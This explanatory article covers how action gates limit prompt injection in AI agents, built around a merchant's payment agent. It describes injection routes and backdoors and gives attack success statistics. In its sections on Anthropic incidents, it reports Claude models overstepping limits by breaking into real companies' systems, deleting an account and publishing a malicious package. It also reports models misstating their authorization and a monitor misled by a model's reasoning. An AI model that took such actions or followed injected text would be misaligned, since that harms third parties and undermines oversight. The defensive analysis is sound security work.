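# How an action gate limits prompt injection from incoming messages and a model's own proposals

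## What is an action gate, and what is it meant to stop?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, paying a bill or changing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. An action gate is a component outside the model that allows or denies each action before it takes effect. Developers build gates because agents read text that strangers can write, such as emails and web pages, and that text can steer the model towards actions the agent's owner never wanted. This is called prompt injection. A gate limits what a steered model can do, but it doesn't make the model harder to steer.

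### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that a developer has described to it by name, purpose and arguments. When the model picks a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run that function with particular arguments, such as a refund of a stated amount. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own"; other software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

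Agents repeat this in a loop. Software first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model works from: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the record of the work so far. The model reads the context and responds with text, tool calls or both. The software runs any calls and adds the results to the context, and the model responds again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks an agent to fix failing tests in a program. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests and reports back, which takes four passes. Larger jobs can chain dozens of calls.

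In every pass of the agent's loop, a tool call is a proposal until it runs, and a gate has to act before then. The loop also feeds tool results back to the model, so a web page the agent fetched in one pass is part of what the model reads before it chooses its next action.

### A merchant's support agent

An online merchant might have a support agent that reads customers' emails and can call two functions on the merchant's payment account. `issue_refund` returns money to a customer, and `update_payout_account` changes the account that receives the merchant's money. Both have legitimate uses. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the model proposes a refund of the purchase price, and the software pays it. The merchant also changes banks occasionally and then needs to update the payout account.

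Now suppose a stranger sends an email whose text gets the model to propose `update_payout_account` with the stranger's account as the argument. The function exists, the agent is allowed to call it, and the argument is a valid account identifier. Software that checks only those things will run the call, and the merchant's future payouts will go to the stranger.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, built these two functions with simulated payments and ran the same malicious proposal twice. Without a gate, the simulated payment system switched to the attacker's account. In the other run, a gate whose list contained only the merchant's verified account denied the call, and the function never ran. Mellafe Zuvic scripted the model's output, so the demonstration shows what happens after a model makes a malicious proposal, not how often models make one.

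### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named it after SQL injection, in which text supplied as data runs as a database command. In direct injection, the attacker is the person addressing the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants the text in content that the model will read while working for somebody else, and demonstrated it on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

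Whether a prompt injection is direct or indirect depends on whom the agent is serving. An injection that a customer types into a merchant's chat window is direct, because the agent there is serving the customer. The same words in an email are an indirect injection if the agent is handling the inbox for the merchant. Both attacks work because the model takes in instructions and content as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

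When an agent has tools, prompt injection does damage through the actions the agent takes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) classes a chatbot's harmful output as a content failure and an agent's harmful action as an authorization failure. This distinction is a large part of the case for an action gate. A filter on incoming mail has to recognize malicious text in any wording an attacker might choose, whereas a gate checks a function name and a few arguments to settle a question with a definite answer, which is whether this agent may take this action now.

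### Where the gate stands

Two kinds of input matter to an agent behind a gate. The first is the network message, meaning any content that reaches the agent from outside, including emails, web pages, tool results and messages from other agents. Even an agent's own tools can return untrustworthy content. The merchant owns the inbox, for example, but anyone can send messages to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses the example of an inbox, which an agent needs permission to read and which is also a source of hostile instructions.

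The other input is the model's proposal. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, recommends treating everything the model outputs as a proposal, not a command. Mellafe Zuvic accordingly treats the tools and the software that runs the loop as trusted, and the model as untrusted because it reads text that attackers can write. This assumes that attackers control only content and cannot alter the tools, the surrounding code or the policy, which is the set of rules that the gate applies.

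A malicious email therefore has to pass through several steps before it can do damage. It enters the context, the model reads it and produces a proposal, and a tool can run only if the gate allows that proposal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) divides the process from proposal to tool call into three phases, "propose", "decide" and "execute". In the first, the model fills in a structured form from a fixed vocabulary of actions. In the second, a checker with no language model in it applies the policy. If the checker allows the action, trusted software turns the form into the real call to the payment system, so the model never issues that call itself.

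An agent keeps running after the gate denies a call. In Anthropic's development kit, developers can attach code that blocks a call before it runs, and the model then receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result. The model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The gate has to check any new attempt as a new proposal.

Mellafe Zuvic lists three places where the gate can run: inside the agent's own program, in a separate process beside it, or in a central gateway that carries all outgoing traffic. The protection is the same in each, provided that every call with an effect on the outside world goes through the gate. Meeting that condition takes some care because Anthropic's own servers run certain tools, including web search, web fetching and code execution, and these have usually finished by the time the developer's program receives the response.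 A gate inside the merchant's program would be too late to stop them, so the merchant would have to leave such tools switched off or depend on the provider's controls.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for the merchant's predicament, the confused deputy, long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. It ran at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Hardy and his colleagues had given it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a valid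 licence, the operating system let it write to the file, and the billing information was lost.

Nobody had broken in, and the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy considers several checks that could be added to the compiler and finds each inadequate. Sending output to a file in another directory is often legitimate, and a list of sensitive file names would need updating with every new file. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, has a privilege and is tricked into misusing it by someone who lacks it.

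The merchant's agent fits the description closely. It holds the credentials for the payment account and reads messages from the stranger, who has none. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which a program acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. The agent is, if anything, more exposed than the compiler, which took one file name from its user and put it in one fixed place. A model under an attacker's influence may take both the choice of function and every argument from an email.

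Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user could give the compiler tokens only for files that the user was allowed to change. Writing on agents often uses the word more loosely, and "capability gating" there means deciding in advance which tools an agent may use. That does not protect a merchant whose agent legitimately needs `update_payout_account`. The merchant needs per-call authorization, which decides whether a specific call, with its specific arguments, is allowed at that moment.

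One of Hardy's complaints applies to anyone who writes such rules. At Tymshare, each new permission to open files created holes in secure programs, and each new restriction broke working programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

One partial defense is to give the deputy fewer privileges to misuse. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. If the merchant changes banks once in five years, the support agent doesn't need `update_payout_account`, and removing it prevents the attack described above. The principle limits damage but doesn't eliminate it, because the support agent is of little use to this merchant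 unless it can issue refunds, and an attacker can target refunds too.

For the privileges that remain, the design to follow is the reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, addressed computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Earlier defences had mostly tried to keep outsiders off the machine, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write and run programs on it. The panel proposed a reference monitor that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

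Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamperproof, because an attacker who can alter the check has defeated it.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works.

The report tests a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, against this list. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the operating system was far too large for anyone to verify.

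All three requirements apply to agents. The policy must be tamperproof as well as the code. If the model could add an account to the merchant's verified list, an injection could corrupt both the list and the proposal, so Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy derive from model output at any stage. Mellafe Zuvic's decision procedure is twenty lines of pseudocode, much smaller than GCOS III, but the software that delivers proposals to it and enforces its decisions needs the same scrutiny.

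The requirement that the check always run is now better known by Saltzer and Schroeder's term, complete mediation. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the permission may have since changed. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) restates the rule for agents, requiring that every route by which an agent can cause a side effect reach the gate before execution. If the merchant's agent can also run arbitrary commands on a machine that stores the payment credentials, it can move the money without going through a gate on `issue_refund`.

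Complete mediation also means checking every action "regardless of source". The gate checks a refund whether the merchant asked for it, a customer's email prompted it or the model arrived at it by its own reasoning. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) extends the check to all programs, "including the operating system itself". The first volume of this Air Force report explains that any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and must then be tamperproof and verifiable. Exempting the model's own ideas would make the model part of that apparatus, and nobody can analyse a language model completely enough to show that it meets those requirements.

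A gate can check every proposal, with no source exempt, and still apply stricter rules to some sources than to others. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that complete mediation itself requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

### Unauthorized actions and other harm

An action gate is meant to prevent unauthorized actions. Saltzer and Schroeder call an act unauthorized when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. A gate checks actions against a policy written beforehand, not against those wishes, so it allows any action the policy permits, even one the merchant would not have approved. For example, suppose the policy permits refunds of up to 200 dollars on recent orders, and an injected email leads the model to propose a 150-dollar refund for a customer who is owed nothing. The gate will allow the refund even if it works perfectly.

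A gate also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* offers a guarantee about authorization, not behaviour. The model may still suggest unsafe actions, but they do not run if the gate denies them. Mellafe Zuvic writes that "containment is not cure". Anderson also described the reference monitor as a device for containing programs, and listed its assumptions, including reliable identification of users and protected communication lines. A gate relies on similar assumptions. If a stranger can log in as the merchant and edit the policy, the gate will enforce the stranger's rules. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers who focus only on protection mechanisms, especially ones that no attacker could defeat by logic, can come to trust the whole system too much.

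Some injections cause harm without a tool call. Greshake and colleagues describe injections that make a model misreport the documents it has read. For example, if the merchant asks the agent to summarize the week's complaints, an injection in one of the emails could make the model leave out a dangerous product fault. The summary reaches the merchant as plain text, so the gate has no tool call to check, and the merchant keeps selling the product.

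## How does an incoming message become a proposed action?

### From the inbox to a proposal

Suppose the merchant asks the support agent to deal with the morning's mail. The model responds with a call to a third function, which reads the inbox. That call is harmless, and a gate would allow it.

The inbox holds eleven new emails, ten from customers and one from the stranger, who has written it to make a change of payout account look like part of the morning's work. The software adds all eleven to the model's context because the model has to read the emails to answer them. The stranger's text can now influence the model's next action, and the stranger needed no password or access to the merchant's computers to get it into the context.

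If the injection succeeds, the model's next output names `update_payout_account` as the function and the stranger's account number as the argument. The model takes the function name from the developer's tool descriptions and the account number from the email. The proposal looks exactly like the one the model would make if the merchant had changed banks and asked for the update.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent only to summarize an inbox, but hidden text in one email leads the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes one of them, without having to pick a victim.

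### One stream of tokens

Before a language model runs, software converts its whole context into a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words and parts of words. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, points out that tool definitions and retrieved emails end up in the same sequence as the developer's instructions. The model computes its next token from the whole sequence, so a sentence in the stranger's email enters the computation in the same way as a sentence from the developer.

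Developers use role markers to show where their instructions end and the user's message begins, or where a tool result starts. But the markers are tokens too. The model learns in training to take account of them, so marking text as a tool result makes the model less likely to follow instructions inside it. How much less likely depends on the training and on everything else in the context. By contrast, an operating system refuses every attempt to write to a read-only file, however persuasive the text.

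OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024 to strengthen the labels through training. Under their "instruction hierarchy", a model learns to rank the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above text from third parties. Rijo objects that "ranking is a preference, not a partition". Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that models don't maintain a usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably produces one.

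An injection doesn't have to look like a command. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave an algebra quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for complete worked answers. The quiz had five questions and an optional challenge. One version also had a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants noticed that the document was odd, but they solved the hidden problem anyway because it resembled the rest of the work. A filter that searches for suspicious orders would have found little to flag. The experiment is weak evidence about theft, though, since solving an extra algebra problem harms nobody, and an assistant that does so might still refuse to move money.

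### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack that programmers know how to prevent. It affects programs that build a query in SQL, a language for querying databases, by pasting a customer's entry, such as a surname, into a command. The database parses the whole string, so if the entry contains characters that end the surname early, the rest of the entry can run as a command.

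Parameterized queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname will go. The database parses the command, which fixes its structure, and only then fills in the customer's entry, so the entry can't change what the command does, whatever characters it contains. Narisetty and colleagues stress that programmers stopped SQL injection with this kind of structural fix, after failing to stop it by recognizing malicious queries. They compare SQL injection to a flaw in old telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same channel as voices. Callers could forge the tones until the industry moved them to a separate channel.

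Unlike SQL, English has no grammar that lets a parser tell instructions from data. "The payout account is now the one below" could be a fact, a request, a quotation or a lie, and its syntax doesn't show which. Narisetty and colleagues note that models are also trained to follow instructions wherever they occur.

Even if every sentence were perfectly labeled with its source, the agent couldn't simply ignore instructions from outsiders. A database never has to carry out a command it finds in the surname field, but the merchant wants the agent to act on customers' emails, such as one that says "Please refund my broken lamp."

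A tool call, unlike the email behind it, does have a grammar, which is why a gate can apply exact rules to it.

### Routes into the context

Email and chat are the simplest routes to the agent, since anyone with its address or a chat window can write to it. Attackers may also control support tickets, product descriptions and retrieved documents, according to Mellafe Zuvic.

With a web page, by contrast, the attacker has to wait for an agent to visit, but can hide the text from human visitors. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites using hidden text to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Images can also steer an agent. Rijo describes a test from StakeBench, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, in which researchers changed a product's image but not its text or ratings. Agents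 then selected the product 76.67% of the time, up from 10%.

Injected text can also reach the model through tool results, which is a less obvious route. An order lookup reads the merchant's own database, but the delivery note in the record contains whatever the customer typed at checkout.

Tool descriptions can carry an injection too. Many agents use tools from other companies, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The tool's provider writes the description, and the software places it in the context before the agent reads any email, so a merchant who screens every incoming message would still miss an injection there. Security writers call this attack "tool poisoning", and Rijo lists it among the weaknesses in the protocol's implementations that researchers documented in July 2025.

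Messages from other agents can contain text those agents have read. The merchant might use one agent to sort the mail and another to handle payments. If the sorting agent includes the stranger's account number in its summary, the payments agent receives the number from a program the merchant owns, with no sign that it came from a stranger. Narisetty and colleagues therefore class the output of other agents as untrusted, along with emails and web pages.

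They put stored memory in the same class. Some agents save notes in one session and load them in later ones. On Monday the stranger's email might lead the agent to save a note that the merchant's bank details have changed. The merchant deletes the email on Tuesday. On Thursday the merchant asks about payouts, the software loads the note, and the model proposes the change in a session that contains no hostile message. A gate that takes the origin of data into account would need a record of the note's origin that lasts as long as the note.

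### Influence and authority

Closing all these routes would leave the merchant with an agent that couldn't read its mail. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposes to let outside content influence what the model proposes while giving it no authority over what runs. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) calls the influence "action induction" and the authority "execution authorization", and defines a violation as follows:

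Violation(c) = Execute(c) and not Permitted(c)

Here c is a tool call. Execute(c) means the call reaches the tool, and Permitted(c) means the user's request, together with the legitimate work so far, authorizes it. The formula has no term for whether an email prompted the call. A refund prompted by a customer's email is not a violation if the merchant's instructions cover it. The stranger's payout change is not a violation either if a gate denies it, because the call never reaches the payment system.

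The paper then distinguishes two uses of outside content. In its example, a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to get the file's location from a search result. The paper calls this "runtime instantiation", which means filling in the details of a task the user has already authorized. If the search result also contains an instruction to send a copy to somebody else, following it would be "authority expansion", because the user never approved that recipient. In the merchant's case, the agent may take an order number for a refund from a customer's email, but it may not take a new payout account from a stranger's email.

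Some requests fall between the two. Suppose the merchant says, "Pay the invoice in the supplier's email." The account number has to come from the email. The paper allows outside content to supply identifiers but not to add recipients, and the account number does both, because it is a detail of an authorized payment and also identifies the recipient. If an attacker has altered the invoice, the merchant has authorized a payment, but not one to the attacker. Somebody still has to decide where the agent may look up the supplier's account. The paper excludes from its scope the more extreme case in which a user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions some outside content contains.

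The definition also assumes that attackers can't alter the tool definitions, so it doesn't cover tool poisoning. It treats an attack as successful only when an unauthorized call takes effect in the outside world, so a malicious plan or a denied proposal doesn't count.

### How often models propose unauthorized calls

Mellafe Zuvic summarizes tests of 27 models that measure what a model attempts, before any action is carried out. A trial counts as a success for the attacker if the model issues an unauthorized call or reproduces a planted secret. The test software blocked real outgoing traffic, so no money moved and no real secret leaked. The results are therefore rates of malicious proposals. How often an attack on a merchant would succeed also depends on what happens to a proposal afterwards.

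The mean rate of unauthorized attempts was 60.3% across 12 cheaper models, which a business might choose for a high volume of routine messages, and 18.9% across 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within each group. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air made the attempt in every trial. Among the flagships, glm-5.2 made it in 8.7% of trials and gemini-3.1-pro-preview in none, but some others had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, and some of the models were already old, so the figures are better evidence that more expensive models tend to be more resistant than of how large the difference is today.

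All of those rates come from task-aligned attacks, which present the dangerous action as something the user's task requires. Mellafe Zuvic also tested crude attacks, which asked for the same action without that framing. The rate of unauthorized attempts rose from 0.283 with crude attacks to 1.000 with task-aligned attacks for glm-4.7, from 0.000 to 0.571 for gemma-3-12b-it, and from 0.027 to 0.459 for mistral-large. Testing with only crude attacks would have missed gemma-3-12b-it's vulnerability.

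Unlike the other models, Latam-GPT had a lower rate in Spanish under task-aligned attacks (0.040) than under crude ones (0.240). Mellafe Zuvic doesn't treat this as proof of robustness, because the model ran in a compressed form and without its native way of making tool calls, which may have made it worse at producing them.

The test closest to the merchant's situation simulated a payment agent on WhatsApp. The attack imitated business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a trusted business contact to redirect payments. Both models tested, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials.

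Mellafe Zuvic's pairs are informative because they change the framing but keep the dangerous action the same. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) extends that kind of control to 14 models, using adaptive attacks and a method that isolates individual variables. Many other comparisons change the model, the tools and the attacks together, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the difference in results.

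StakeBench shows why attack success rates are hard to compare across tests. Rijo reports that indirect injection succeeded between 41.67% and 68.16% of the time in 3,168 trials on two web agents. An attack in this benchmark can succeed by quietly disadvantaging a competing seller, even if the shopper still gets an acceptable recommendation. That is much easier to achieve than changing a payout account, and it may involve no unauthorized call.

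### Repeated attempts and developers' own figures

A stranger whose first email fails can send another. Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how repeated attempts change an attack's chance of success. Narisetty and colleagues cite the company's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, and SuperAlign cites those for its successor, Opus 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, covers Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

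| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63.0% at 100 | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | SuperAlign |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 19 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan | 0.1% | Near zero at 100 | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |

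If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same independent chance p of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, at 33.6% and 63.0%, probably because some scenarios resisted almost every attempt while others gave way early. A merchant whose set-up resembles one of the weak scenarios would then face a higher risk than the measured rates.

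The model's tools matter as much as the number of attempts. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, and Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%. When the model had a restricted set of coding tools, the rate after 200 attempts was zero, with or without the safeguards.

Later models resist prompt injection better on Anthropic's tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the June 2026 system card that adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 resisted injection as well as Fable 5 or better in coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. The September tests include a Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios, in which the attacker's goals range from data theft to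 unintended financial transactions. Anthropic counts how often an attacker gets the model to follow an injected instruction. Its tests also include the effect of a safeguard that can hand a request to an older model, so the results are for a product with some protection already in place.

Outside readers have been less impressed. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a decline in how well Mythos 5 and its safeguards block prompt injection. It says the card reports this decline, but without emphasis and under a reassuring headline.

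In OpenAI's tests, its models resisted direct prompt injection, which comes from the user, better than indirect injection, which comes through content the model reads. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for that model as 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect, or about one failure in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. Attacks that reach the agent through the merchant's inbox are indirect, the kind these models resist less well.

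Google's disclosures have been harder to use. Its model card for Gemini 3 claimed that the model resisted prompt injection better than earlier models, but VentureBeat found no absolute attack success rates in it. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* provides an outside measurement for Gemini 4. It tests 22 models on long office tasks, with attacks aimed at outcomes such as data theft, ransomware and unauthorized changes to systems. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The margins of error for Astra and Fable are around four percentage points, so the results don't reliably show which of those two is more resistant.

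PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in finding attacks that work, while developers have an interest in tests that their models pass. The gap between 0.41% for Fable 5 on coding tasks and 10.0% for the newer Fable 5.2 on office tasks is probably due more to differences between the tests than between the models. Even a low success rate matters when an attack is easy to repeat. At 0.1% per attempt, the lowest single-attempt rate in the table, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would produce one malicious proposal on average.

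## Why treat the model's own proposals as untrusted?

Prompt injection is only one reason the merchant's agent might propose paying the wrong account. The model could misread an invoice and take a supplier's account number for the merchant's new one. It could decide, on poor grounds, that changing the payout account would help finish its task. Or, before the merchant used the model, somebody could have trained it to have a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Each case results in the same tool call, and the gate compares the account number with the same list.

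Mellafe Zuvic calls this "compromise-source independence" and applies it to injections and tampered models. Detecting a backdoor in a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is an unsolved problem, but a gate can deny a payout to an unlisted account without detecting one. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues extend the idea to cases with no attacker. They treat the agent as untrusted "whether because of an attack, model failure, or ordinary task pursuit", and their gate's guarantees don't depend on knowing which of these is the cause.

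The argument covers only tool calls that pass through the gate. Some tampered model files contain ordinary malicious code that runs when software loads the model, before the model proposes anything for the gate to check. Mellafe Zuvic adds that a gate neither detects nor repairs a poisoned model, so denying a call leaves its cause in place.

The cause of an agent's misbehavior can be hard to find. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted documents that looked like company policy in the shared memory of three cooperating agents, which then disclosed prohibited identifiers in their reports. An attribution method based on the agents' logs attributed the disclosures to the model in all 64 cases, although nobody had altered the model. Retraining it would have left the documents in place. The researchers' own method, which tests which stored entry was responsible,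 identified the right one 87.5% of the time.

### The incidents at Anthropic

Models can also take harmful actions without an injection or a backdoor. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a fuller analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

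All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't complete the task on its assigned target. It found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
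- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It then broke into an unrelated system, but stopped when it recognized a real company's name.
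- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work, and the model went on to enter a third party's machine.

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September it still named the configuration error as the immediate cause, but also judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on (biased reasoning) and had been willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task (recklessness). It found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

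The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with a reminder to leave out-of-scope systems alone. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule in a gate doesn't lose effect this way, because software applies it to every call.

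Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet. The model took unauthorized actions on live systems in that test too, so this behavior doesn't require the access to be accidental.

Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments would have prevented the four incidents. A gate with a list of permitted machines might also have prevented them, but only if someone had written the list and the gate had covered every route. The internal research model reached the internet through its target machines, which it was supposed to contact, so a gate that checked only the first connection would have allowed that traffic.

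### Reasons, approvals and labels

A proposal may come with an explanation, such as "The merchant confirmed the new account this morning." Whatever led the model to make a bad proposal could also have led it to write a false explanation, so a gate shouldn't treat the explanation as evidence.

The Mythos 5 incident shows how persuasive a model's reasons can be. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that reviews an agent's actions afterward. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

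A model's claims that it has approval are no more reliable. Anthropic interrupted replays of the Opus 4.7 incident to ask the model whether it had authorization to access the real company's system, and it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

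A gate needs to look up approvals in a record that the model can't write to. The gate in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count the words "user-confirmed" in a model's notes as approval. It accepts only confirmations that the platform recorded when the user gave them. Millstone and colleagues require approvals to arrive on a channel that the agent can't read or forge, and to apply only to the exact request that the approver saw.

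This last condition matters even when an approval is genuine. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, an approval didn't cover the action the agent carried out. In the other five, the facts behind the approval had changed before the agent acted. If the merchant approves a 40-dollar refund, a gate must not accept that approval for a 400-dollar one.

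The model shouldn't assign its own labels or permissions either. If it could mark a payout change as "low risk", it could choose a weaker check, so Xu and colleagues take risk labels from the tool's definition and a policy review. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the platform identifies the calling agent to the gate. An agent that could state its own identity might escape the stricter policy written for it. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, likewise requires the people deploying an agent to supply the labels recording where data came from, and it can't compensate if they mark the wrong source as trusted.

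### The circularity argument

A policy written by the model is untrusted for the same reason. An attacker who controls the model's output can choose the account in a proposal, but that is of little use if the list of permitted accounts comes from the merchant's own records. If the model also writes the list, the attacker can add the chosen account to it, and the proposal will pass the check.

Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular. The ban on model output in the policy also covers indirect routes. A model must not draft the list in advance, fill it in at the start of a session or influence a source the gate later uses to refresh it. The ban on drafting in advance is the most debatable, because today's injected email can't alter a list that a model drafted last month and the merchant then checked and locked. But a backdoored model could have slipped an extra account into the draft, and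 the merchant would have had to notice it.

People describe tasks in ordinary language, so a model can help by turning a request like "deal with this week's refunds" into exact limits. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the governed model does this, a manipulated prompt could give the model extra authority before the gate checks anything. One of their suggestions is to show the user the proposed limits in plain words and ask for approval, which takes more of the user's time.

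Another way to limit the danger is to let additional rules tighten a policy but never loosen it. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the owner of the data sets the limits on what any agent may do, and a second policy can only tighten those limits for a particular agent. People write both policies, but the same structure would limit the harm from a bad rule proposed by a model. Such a rule could block legitimate refunds, but it couldn't add the stranger's account to the merchant's list.

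### Model output that returns as input

A model's output often becomes input to another model, or to the same model in a later session. When the stranger's claim about the payout account reaches the payments agent in a summary or saved note, it may read like an instruction from the merchant, although no model has checked it with the merchant.

Xu and colleagues call this laundering, because a summary can keep the content of an outside message but lose the fact that it came from outside. They had six small, older models write memories from malicious material in simulated office tasks. Between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented the outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similarly authoritative. Xu and colleagues propose a rule that a claim in a summary has no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the platform has recorded a specific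 approval. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains that software has to record the source when it writes the memory, because checking the wording later can't recover information that the summary discarded.

Newer models also store false claims, though some far less often than others. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents could get assistants to save invented facts about their users. GPT-5.5 saved them up to 99.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 invented facts meant to influence its later actions. When an assistant retrieved a false memory in a new session, it took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of simulated tasks, depending on the model.

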